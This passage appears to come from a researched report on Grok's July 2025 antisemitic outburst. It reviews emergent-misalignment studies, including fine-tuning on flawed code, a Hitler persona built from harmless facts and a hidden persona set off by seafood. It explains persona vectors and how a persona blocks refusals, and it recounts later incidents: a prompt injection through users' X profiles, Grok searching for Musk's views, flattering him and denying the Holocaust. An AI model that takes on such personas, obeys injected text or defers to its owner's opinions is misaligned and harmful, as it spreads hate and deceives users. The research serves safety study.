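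A persona makes little difference in some models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that dictator personas made Qwen and DeepSeek clearly more toxic but had almost no such effect on Tencent's Hunyuan. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 models and concluded that researchers had overestimated the effects of personas, which shrank as models became more capable.

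That conclusion is encouraging, but it concerns a different problem. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task such as judging whether a sentence is polite. Their personas also specified a gender, race, religion or disability rather than an attitude. Prompts that set a personality can also affect more capable models. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts significantly changed the safety test results of GPT-4.1, a much larger model than Cao's.

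The most direct test of Bicking's objection would be to give other companies' models xAI's July instructions and the same threads, then count the hateful replies. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. *Don't Change My View* cannot replace it, because the paper's baseline includes the permission to be politically incorrect.

### Training on one fault and getting many

The most dramatic evidence for the hypothesis comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research nonprofit, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when the researchers then asked about other subjects,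 the models praised the Nazis and recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom. When a user complained about her husband, one model suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less, and GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked it for code. Training on a small set of numbers with ugly associations, such as the neo-Nazi symbol 1488, had a similar effect to training on the bad code.

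The code-trained model gave malicious answers to innocent questions, but it refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. They also compared it with models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous questions. When asked something innocent, such as what it wished for, the code-trained model gave malicious answers much more often than those models did. So a model's refusals may not show what opinions it will volunteer, and a test that only counts refused requests would have missed most of what was wrong with the code-trained model.

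Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, gave his preferred explanation in a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours. He said that in a chat, the model simulates an assistant with a particular character, and fine-tuning on sabotaged code gives it evidence about what that character is. The training text contains few people who are kind and honest about everything except Python, but many who are bad in many ways, so the model comes to simulate an assistant who is broadly bad. Evans said his team can't fully explain why this happens, since neural networks can also learn narrow habits.

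*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives his argument some support. Models could learn the narrow fault by itself, but the general fault was a measurably more stable and efficient solution. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to distrust anyone's intuition, including a company's, about what else will change when a model's character is changed.

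### Ninety harmless facts about Hitler

Every training example in the code experiment contained a fault. Evans's team then tried to produce misalignment from examples with nothing wrong in them. They wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer or soup. The answers were Adolf Hitler's, but none named him, and the team left out politics. No single answer identified him, since many people like Wagner, but together the answers fitted only him.

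After fine-tuning on these answers, a GPT model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and correctly named his mother. When it was asked about politics, which the fine-tuning had not covered, its answers expressed his views and included talk of reclaiming territory for Germany. Evans told Qureshi that the same method worked with American presidents, including early ones who have far less written about them online.

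The model had learned about Hitler long before this training. The new examples only established which character to play, and the model filled in the rest from what it had already learned. A filter that checked each example for harmful content would have passed all 90, because they were harmful only in combination.

Evans also described an attempt to dilute bad training data. His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained seafood, in which case they also contained something poisonous. The model then behaved well on most subjects. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but proposed stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A persona can therefore stay hidden until something in the prompt resembles the context in which the model learned it, so good behaviour in one setting, such as a private chat, doesn't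 prove that a model will behave well in another.

### A toxic persona and several sarcastic ones

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at each layer. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They can then steer the model by adding that direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

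Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to find what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every dataset of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, while matching datasets of correct advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, to see which of 2.1 million features had become more active. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

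The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The size of its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. It also gave early warning, rising when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

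Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. One responds to long passages of satirical bad advice, another to sarcasm in reported speech, a third to sarcastic characters in fiction and a fourth to scathing reviews. In logs of real chats, the first three responded most to users' instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Steering with the reported-speech feature made GPT-4o more likely to get facts wrong, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature made it more likely to recommend breaking the law but did not increase factual errors. This result makes it less surprising that FitzGerald and colleagues found that fun mode made Grok vaguer about what was true.

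Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's features for sarcasm and malice are distinct, but much more alike than randomly chosen features. This doesn't mean that asking a chatbot for sarcasm makes it evil. They picked these features because they increase misalignment, and they adjusted the steering strength for each one, up to the point where a tenth of the answers became incoherent. An ordinary request for a dry joke presumably activates the same features far less.

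The researchers also read the private reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, after rewarding it for bad answers. Sometimes it wrote that it should adopt a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. The damage was easy to undo, at least in this artificial case, since fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on little more than a hundred examples of secure code brought it almost back to normal.

Some evidence goes against the persona explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire about moral values to models trained on insecure code and to ordinary models playing eight toxic characters. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness. The code-trained models still scored high on both, and scored higher than before on other values. The researchers interpreted this as the assistant's character breaking down rather than a villain replacing it. Both may happen in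 different models, but it is at best a simplification to say that the model turned into a bad person.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a simpler way of finding such directions, which Anthropic developed under the name of persona vectors. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the procedure. The researcher starts with a trait and a description of it, and a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers the same questions under both. The persona vector *v* at a given layer is then a difference between two averages:

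*v* = (mean activation in answers that show the trait) − (mean activation in answers that suppress it)

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* as the model produces each word:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In Lambert's illustration with a vector for "evil", a model at *α* = 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice but is still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

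The vectors can also predict how strongly an answer will show the trait before the model writes it. The researcher measures how far the activations point along *v* at the last word of the prompt. For a reply bot, that word comes after the system prompt, the thread and the user's request, so the measurement would reflect all three. The same measurement on training examples identifies those likely to shift a model's personality, including some that an ordinary filter would miss. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that persona vectors both predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

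Christina Lu and colleagues extended the method to more than 275 characters. Lambert reports that the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's normal assistant. Engineers and analysts were close to it, and tricksters, bards and bohemians were furthest from it. An irreverent persona probably moves a model toward the tricksters. That isn't dangerous by itself, but in the same research a model that had drifted from its assistant character during an emotional conversation told a distressed user that it wanted to be their "only connection". When the researchers limited how far the activations could drift, the model warned the user against isolation instead.

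Personas of this kind exist before a company does any post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. They found usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining on raw text, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Post-training had weakened the unwanted personas without removing them.

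The same study gives a good reason to treat rudeness and malice as separate traits. The model became less inclined to be impolite in the first stage of post-training, when it learned from examples of polite answers. It became less inclined to be evil or to flatter the user only in the next stage, when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. If different training stages suppress the two traits, a developer can in principle allow rudeness while still suppressing malice.

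### How a persona gets past a refusal

Cao also examined activations inside the three small models to see why traits reverse their decisions. Without a trait, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, and the line between the two averages gives a scale for how harmful the model represents a request to be. Most traits moved harmful requests towards the harmless end. Four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation in shifts between traits. A persona may thus make a model comply by changing how it represents the request, rather than by removing its ability to refuse.

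*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers steered a Llama model towards a compliant persona, which suppressed its refusals on a set of 313 safety prompts. When they then removed the persona direction at one late layer, the model refused 96.8% of the prompts, almost as many as the 97.4% it refused without steering. Removing a random direction instead left refusals at 1.6%. The persona had blocked the model's ability to refuse without destroying it. Removing the persona direction restored refusals only within a narrow band of late layers.

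If traits interfere with refusals along only four directions, training may be able to block the interference. Cao tested this by training models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts to bring their activations under each trait back towards normal along those four directions. Gemma's flip rate on harmful requests fell from 18.1% to 4.7%, and the share it refused rose from 77% to 92%, with no loss of general ability. The other two models' flip rates fell by more than half. These results suggest that developers can partly control the size of the persona effect.

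### Rude models that still refuse

Some models are both irreverent and careful. Lambert describes a small Llama model that researchers fine-tuned into several characters and then asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and recommended legal supplements. The casual and poetic versions declined too, each in its own voice. This example covers only one question and one model, but xAI advertised the same behaviour in 2023, when Grok answered a request for a cocaine recipe with a joke. Migliarini and colleagues also give an example of Grok explaining muscle proteins accurately in foul language.

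A stricter test changes a model's tone in training while keeping the content the same. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes such a test by an independent researcher. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote answers about topics from Wikipedia, and another model rewrote them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked the rewritten answers and removed any that insulted the reader or added prejudice, which left about 2,000. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of the Llama model on the profane answers and another on the originals, then asked both copies the questions from Betley's study.

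The sweary model became much coarser and somewhat more selfish. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and found that only a small minority were clearly malicious, though the control model had produced none. Most sounded like a person who swears a lot. For example, one answer insulted a bored user and told them to be more specific. Even the harmful answers sounded more like an unpleasant person than a film villain.

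When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the sweary model often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage and an extreme redistribution of wealth. So the change in tone also changed the model's opinions, as the hypothesis predicts, but swearing has no fixed political direction. If an operator specifies only a tone, the model infers which opinions go with it from whatever other cues the prompt contains.

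The judge model in this experiment was biased by tone. It gave a harmless but profane description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100. The researcher then switched to another judge and told it to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Studies that use one model to grade another may therefore exaggerate the danger of rude personas.

In *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist later compared vectors from several misaligned models and found that training on profanity had moved a model in a different direction from training on other bad data. The result is preliminary, and it seems to conflict with *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, in which different kinds of bad data led to the same direction. It agrees with the evidence from OLMo 3 that rudeness and malice are partly separate. But coarse training data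 is not entirely safe, since *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports some misalignment after training on answers that were merely scatological.

### What carries over to Grok

The rates from the fine-tuning experiments don't apply to Grok's July posts, because Betley's 20% and the Hitler model's new identity came from changes to the models' weights, while xAI reported only a change to a prompt. The experiments would be much more directly relevant if xAI had also retrained Grok that summer.

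*Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested 24 personas on a Llama model, once through the system prompt and once by steering the model's activations, and the ranking of the personas from safest to least safe reversed between the two methods. A persona that looks harmless under one method can be among the least safe under the other, so a study that uses steering vectors cannot establish which line of xAI's prompt was dangerous.

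Prompts are nevertheless linked to these internal traits. Researchers find persona vectors by using system prompts that tell a model to show a trait. Wang and colleagues' toxic feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and especially to those that tell the model to adopt a persona. A prompt can therefore activate the same features that bad training strengthens, but only while it is in the model's context.

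The prompting studies are the closest match to Grok's case, but most of their personas, such as a dictator or a bad person, were blunter than anything in xAI's instructions. xAI asked for a "maximally based" AI that was unafraid to offend and wrote like a human. That is nearer to Cao's traits, which flipped between 9% and 18% of small models' decisions on harmful requests. An effect of that size would make a bot unreliable but would not make it express Nazi views.

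In Grok's case, though, the thread could supply opinions that the prompt didn't specify. The studies described here mostly gave the model a persona and a request, without posts from strangers adding to either. Deshpande and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, because most of their personas became much more toxic when the user also asked for something hostile.

A small effect is also more serious on a public account than in a laboratory. On an account that answers thousands of requests a day, an instruction that spoiled one reply in a hundred would put dozens of bad posts on X daily.

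The effect of the July prompt lines on another company's model would depend mostly on that model's post-training. The same kind of persona prompt eliminated most of GPT-4o mini's refusals but left most of Claude 3 Haiku's in place. Nobody has published comparable figures for Grok 3 with and without a persona. Willison suggested that the bot's failure was so severe because xAI's safety training was looser, which the differences between models make plausible but cannot confirm.

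Although the experiment with Hitler's tastes involved training, it suggests that the lines of a prompt should be read together as well as separately. Most of the deprecated lines are defensible individually, since many good writers are funny, blunt, sceptical of authority and quick to match the mood of a conversation. But someone who has all these traits, never cites a source and enjoys offending the politically correct is a much more specific character, and one that appears often in the internet text used to train models.

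## The rollback, and whether it held

An operator can delete such a character from a prompt in seconds, but first someone has to notice the trouble, stop it and find the lines responsible. xAI restarted the reply bot within four days of stopping it. The repair apparently removed the cause of the 8 July outburst, since nothing on that scale seems to have followed. However, Grok still posted antisemitic claims afterwards, and publicity about the July posts soon caused a new fault in Grok 4.

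### From the first warning to the apology

xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. The Steinberg exchange started at about 8 am Pacific time, and xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 pm. Over those roughly seven hours, the bot kept posting and praised Hitler. Even if staff didn't notice the replies until just before noon, they left the bot running for another three hours.

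xAI did not need to know the cause to pause the bot. A pause would have inconvenienced people who wanted a fact checked, but they could have used the private chat. Instead, the company apparently spent part of the day deleting individual posts while the bot wrote new ones. There was a well-known precedent. In 2016 Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than a day after its release, and Microsoft took it down and apologised, as NPR recounts.

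The table lists xAI's main steps, in Pacific time.

| Step | When | What it could fix | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting posts | During 8 July | Fewer people would find them on X | Screenshots, or the cause |
| Stopping text replies | 8 July, 3:13 pm | All new written posts | The cause |
| Checking for hate speech before posting | Announced 8 July, about 4 pm | Open hatred, whatever its cause | Coded or scholarly-sounding antisemitism |
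| Deleting the "politically incorrect" line | 8 July, by 6:50 pm | The permission | The tone instructions, which came from other code |
| Removing the deprecated code | Announced 12 July | The lines xAI blamed | The weekend's replies, or the model's training |
| Publishing the new prompt | Announced 12 July | Outsiders could read the intended wording | Text that other code might add |

Stopping the text replies was the only step certain to work at once. NPR reported that the bot still answered requests with images for a while, then stopped doing that too.

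At about 6 pm Eastern time, minutes before the shutdown, Grok was condemning "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally", according to Czopek. It had both praised and condemned Hitler earlier that day, so this did not show that xAI had repaired it.

An hour later xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Peters noted in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that the company did not say what it had done. Czopek asked xAI what steps it was taking and got no reply. The measure could have been a second model that checks each answer, a list of banned words, or something else.

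Such a check works even if the cause is unknown, but it can miss coded language like "every damn time". Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, quotes another July post, in which Grok wrote that Hitler would target "the rootless cosmopolitans bleeding the nation dry". "Rootless cosmopolitan" is an old code phrase for Jews, and a list of banned words would probably miss it too. A model that checks the whole reply would do better, though it would also block some harmless answers about history. xAI promised the check only for Grok's posts on X, not its private chats.

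Peters found that the "politically incorrect" line was gone from the published prompt by 9:50 pm Eastern time, more than three and a half hours after the shutdown. If xAI changed the live prompt at the same time as the copy on GitHub, the deletion did not end the antisemitic posts, because the bot had already stopped writing. It could only have made the bot safer to restart. Permission to be politically incorrect was back in Grok 4's prompt within a week.

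In its apology of 12 July, xAI said it had removed the code that brought back the deprecated instructions. Engadget reported that the company also said it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Refactoring means reorganising code, usually without changing what it is meant to do. Removing the code was the right fix for the fault xAI described. But the company gave no details of the refactoring, so it is hard to tell whether another forgotten set of instructions could return in another way.

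xAI had already reversed two other changes to Grok's prompt that year. In February 2025 users found that it had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made the change and the company had undone it as soon as users pointed it out. After the "white genocide" replies in May, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review, as Czopek describes. The July fault came through a code update instead, which that review may not have covered. The company was good at undoing changes quickly but kept letting bad ones through.

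### "MechaHitler" comes back as a surname

By the time xAI apologized, Grok was posting again, and some users were asking for "MechaHitler" to return. Grok told one of them that MechaHitler was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". Three days later, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, had been calling itself by that name.

The company's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, traced this to web search. When users asked "What is your surname?", the model searched the internet and found the meme about the July posts.

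The deprecated instructions played no part in this, and xAI had already removed them. A rollback restores an earlier version of the company's own text, but by then the July posts had also spread across the web in screenshots, jokes and news reports. Deleting the originals from X did not remove those copies. Accurate coverage had to mention the name even when it condemned the posts, which made the name easier for the search to find.

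Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots with live access to the internet carry more risk because they seem to take in new information as it appears. Grok 4 took in information about Grok itself. The same pages may also end up in the training data of later models, and no search setting can prevent that.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok 4 had a similar problem with opinions. Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. It searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and cited his position in its reasoning. Other users saw such searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, according to The Decoder, but a question about the best type of mango did not trigger one.

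Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison thought the model used them as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI similarly said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them.

The wording of the question mattered. When users asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok drew on a range of sources and made tables of arguments for and against. This supports xAI's account, since users who phrase the question impersonally aren't asking for the model's own opinion. But AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views when users asked "Should we colonize Mars?", another question that doesn't refer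 to Grok's opinion. This is a weak counterexample, because Musk is so closely associated with Mars that even a neutral researcher might look up his views.

xAI could not solve either problem by rolling back the prompt, because neither came from a line it could delete. It had to add instructions. On 15 July it told Grok 4 that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". In a separate file, it wrote that for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that the model should avoid searching. It later added the words "even when asked", Willison noted.

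The second instruction should prevent the false surname, but it could also make Grok less likely to answer accurately about the episode, which it had already denied to some users. A user who asks what Grok did on 8 July is asking about its behaviour, and the best sources on that are news reports. A model that finished its training before the episode and follows this instruction will have almost no information about what happened.

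On 13 July xAI had also added a note to Grok's prompt, which said that relying on its developers' public statements was not the desired policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Retraining would be the better remedy, because a line in the prompt has to counteract the model's tendency in every answer and has no effect in products that run without that prompt. It is unclear whether xAI ever made this fix.

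### The record since July 2025

In September 2025 Grok named an innocent Canadian man as the killer of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist. The claim had started with an X account posing as a television station. As with the woman in the Steinberg screenshot, Grok confidently attached a name to a serious accusation. The deprecated instructions aren't needed to explain this mistake, since a bot that relies too readily on strangers' posts can make it even in a polite tone.

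The most serious later case of antisemitism came on 17 November 2025. A user asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, and it replied in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. It wrote that the plans showed rooms designed for using Zyklon B, the poison the Nazis used for mass murder, against typhus, and it cited the ventilation as evidence. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) compares the reply to remarks by the Holocaust denier David Irving. More than a million people saw the post, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*.

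The Auschwitz Memorial publicly objected that the reply distorted history. DW reported that Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the Nazis had killed more than a million people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Storyboard18 found that Grok's answers about Auschwitz seemed accurate again the same week. French prosecutors added Grok's comments to their existing investigation of X.

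This was only partly like July. Grok again replied in a thread about extremism with an extremist's claim, but this time it imitated a pedantic historian, not a jeering troll, so an instruction to be engaging or to offend people explains little. The closest precedent is its May 2025 reply questioning the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which also presented denial as careful scepticism. *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) also reports French posts listing Jewish public figures, which sound more like the lists of names in July.

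The French reply is also the clearest evidence about the check that xAI promised on 8 July. Either the check was no longer running on the bot's French replies, or it failed to catch Holocaust denial, one of the best-known forms of antisemitism. Such a failure would not be surprising, since the reply discussed ventilation and typhus and contained no abuse.

Later that week Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). It also claimed he could beat Mike Tyson at boxing. Users competed to find the silliest thing it would say he was best at. Musk said people had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", and many of the posts disappeared.

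Musk had given nearly the same explanation in July, when he called Grok too compliant, and both explanations are incomplete in the same way. Users did encourage the more absurd posts, but they did so because Grok was already flattering Musk in answers to ordinary comparisons. The praise is more like Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions than like the antisemitic posts, because the praise and the searches both gave far too much weight to the owner's merits or views. xAI had said four months earlier that it was working on a fix for the searches. It had also released a new model, Grok 4.1, the same week as the praise, which may have contributed.

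Grok also continued to produce abuse on request. In its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media found that Grok used sexually violent language even with Kids Mode on, and responded inappropriately when testers wrote something "edgy" or offensive. This resembles the posts that users requested about Will Stancil. The testing took place months after xAI removed the deprecated lines, which suggests that those lines were not the only reason Grok complied with such requests.

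In August 2026 users got Grok to post a baseless claim that Musk looked at images of child sexual abuse, and then a call to kill him. They had put the statements in their own X profiles, and Grok repeated them, InternetUA reported, drawing on an article in Futurism. Grok's explanation, when a user requested one, was "prompt injection", meaning that it had treated text written by outsiders as an instruction. Grok's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable, but this one fits what the users had done.

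Of all the later incidents, this one worked most like July's, because text from strangers reached the model along with the request and controlled the answer. In July, xAI had instructed the bot to follow the posts around it, but the August users succeeded without such an instruction. They also put their text in profiles, where few people would look. Someone reading the thread would see an ordinary question and a shocking answer, and might easily conclude that Grok had produced it unprompted. To prevent this, xAI would have to keep profile text away from the model or train the model much better to treat it only as information, since deleting a bad line from the prompt does not solve the problem.

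Grok was still inconsistent about racism in November 2026. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a meme that complained of "white guilt" and played down the Atlantic slave trade. Musk replied to it and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes and quoted posts in which the account's owner wrote that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment".

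The second answer is to Grok's credit, since it was specific about the evidence and embarrassing to Grok's owner. The first mixed fact with insinuation, the same fault as in the Hollywood replies of July 2025. Grok may also have simply given each person the answer their question seemed to invite, though two replies are too few to tell.

### Tests against other chatbots

Incidents like these show what Grok can write, but not how often it does so or whether its rivals do better. The largest comparison comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 topics in three areas: classic prejudice against Jews, bias against Zionists or Zionism, and other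 kinds of extremism.

ADL's researchers tested the models with five kinds of task: survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. They tried to act like average users rather than people set on causing trouble. Human and AI evaluators then judged the answers. A model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it complied, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency.

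| Model | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok came last in ADL's test by ten points. xAI had removed the deprecated instructions by August, so they cannot explain the result. The test also didn't include the hostile users who goaded the reply bot in July. The low score therefore suggests a lasting weakness in how Grok handled such material, although the "politically incorrect" permission may have contributed if it was active during ADL's chats.

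A model could lose points for accurately summarising a hateful document without objecting to it, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that it expressed prejudice 79% of the time. The six models did worst on document summaries, and some people would say that a user who asks for a summary should simply get one. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism amounts to prejudice, and ADL's overall score includes its own judgement on that. The models generally did better against classic antisemitic tropes, such as the claim that Jews control the media, than in the other two areas.

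The result is hard to dismiss as hostility to Musk. NPR notes that ADL, unlike many other Jewish organisations, had defended him earlier in 2025, though ADL called the July update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". A better objection is that ADL tested chats, while the July posts came from a public bot with its own prompt. Testing chats may well have made Grok look better, since Common Sense Media found the public account less guarded than the app.

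The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reports that when ADL tested the most widely used chatbots in Persian, they failed "without exception" to recognise and reject antisemitism as well as they did in English. The Algemeiner's *Silicon Valley’s Language Models Don’t Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says* covered the same research in July 2026. Grok therefore shares this weakness with other chatbots, but it matters more for a bot that posts publicly in many languages. Grok's targets in July 2025 included Polish and Turkish politicians, and its worst later post was in French. A company that tests its repairs only in English could easily miss such failures.

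Tests of newer versions are less informative about antisemitism. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* rates models on standards drawn from European AI and human rights law. It gives 66 out of 100 to Grok 4.1 Fast, from November 2025, and 60 to a version of Grok 4.20, from February 2026. On this broader measure Grok is much closer to its rivals, such as DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, at 65, and Gemini 3 Flash, at 67. But the newer version scored slightly lower than the older one, so Grok's general behaviour had not obviously improved.

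The company released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable test of how they handle antisemitism. ADL scored a version of Grok that the company has since withdrawn, and the current versions could be considerably better or no better.

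## How governments and customers responded

A Turkish court acted against Grok on 9 July 2025, the day after the worst posts, and Poland complained to the European Commission the same day. One American agency dropped a planned deal with xAI, then agreed to a similar one in September. As of December 2026, no government seems to have fined xAI for anything Grok wrote that week in July.

### Turkey's orders

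A Turkish court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, ordered 50 posts by the @grok account blocked. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. According to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*, the court cited national security and public order. X deleted some of the posts and hid the others from users in Turkey.

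Prosecutors also obtained a ban on Grok as a whole and sent it to the telecoms regulator, but nobody enforced it. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* pointed out that Grok is so closely tied to X that it was unclear whether the regulator could block one without the other. In September a court ordered a block on the whole @grok account under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law. The block would have left the private chat available, and X had not complied when bianet reported the order. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes another use of Article 8/A.

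Turkey was the first country to censor Grok, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), but its courts also restrict a great deal of journalism. The authorities blocked more than 232,000 websites and domain names in 2025, and press freedom groups say Article 8/A lets them do so without proper judicial scrutiny. None of the insults prosecutors listed concerned Jews. The orders dealt only with Grok's posts and did not require xAI to change Grok's instructions.

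### Poland's complaint and the Commission's investigation

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, asked Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, to open an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In his letter, he argued that the harm had come about not "by accident, but by design", because xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements (Stieffatre, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*).

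Gawkowski wrote this three days before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions. He was probably half right, since xAI chose the published line deliberately. But heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reports that he also complained of "erratic replies full of swear words", and the lines that best explain those replies came back by mistake.

The Commission said it took the matter extremely seriously. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the DSA required X to assess and reduce the risks that Grok would harm fundamental rights or spread illegal content, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026). On 14 July the Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting on 15 July, according to Kolodny's *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, had asked for a formal inquiry. In September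 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. It did not open a formal investigation of Grok until 26 January 2026, after a different scandal.

In late December 2025 many X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok over the images, PBS reported, and both restored access within about three weeks. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, French police searched X's Paris offices in an inquiry that also covers Holocaust denial, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the law. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in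 December 2026. Regulators had a much easier case than in July because sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, while antisemitic speech is mostly lawful in the United States and its legality in Europe depends on the country and the wording. The victims were also identifiable people who could complain and sue. In July xAI had silenced the bot within a day, so there was little left for an urgent order to stop. This time Grok went on producing sexualised images for weeks after the first complaints.

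On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as unfinished. The same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. At that pace, it would reach preliminary findings on Grok in late summer 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

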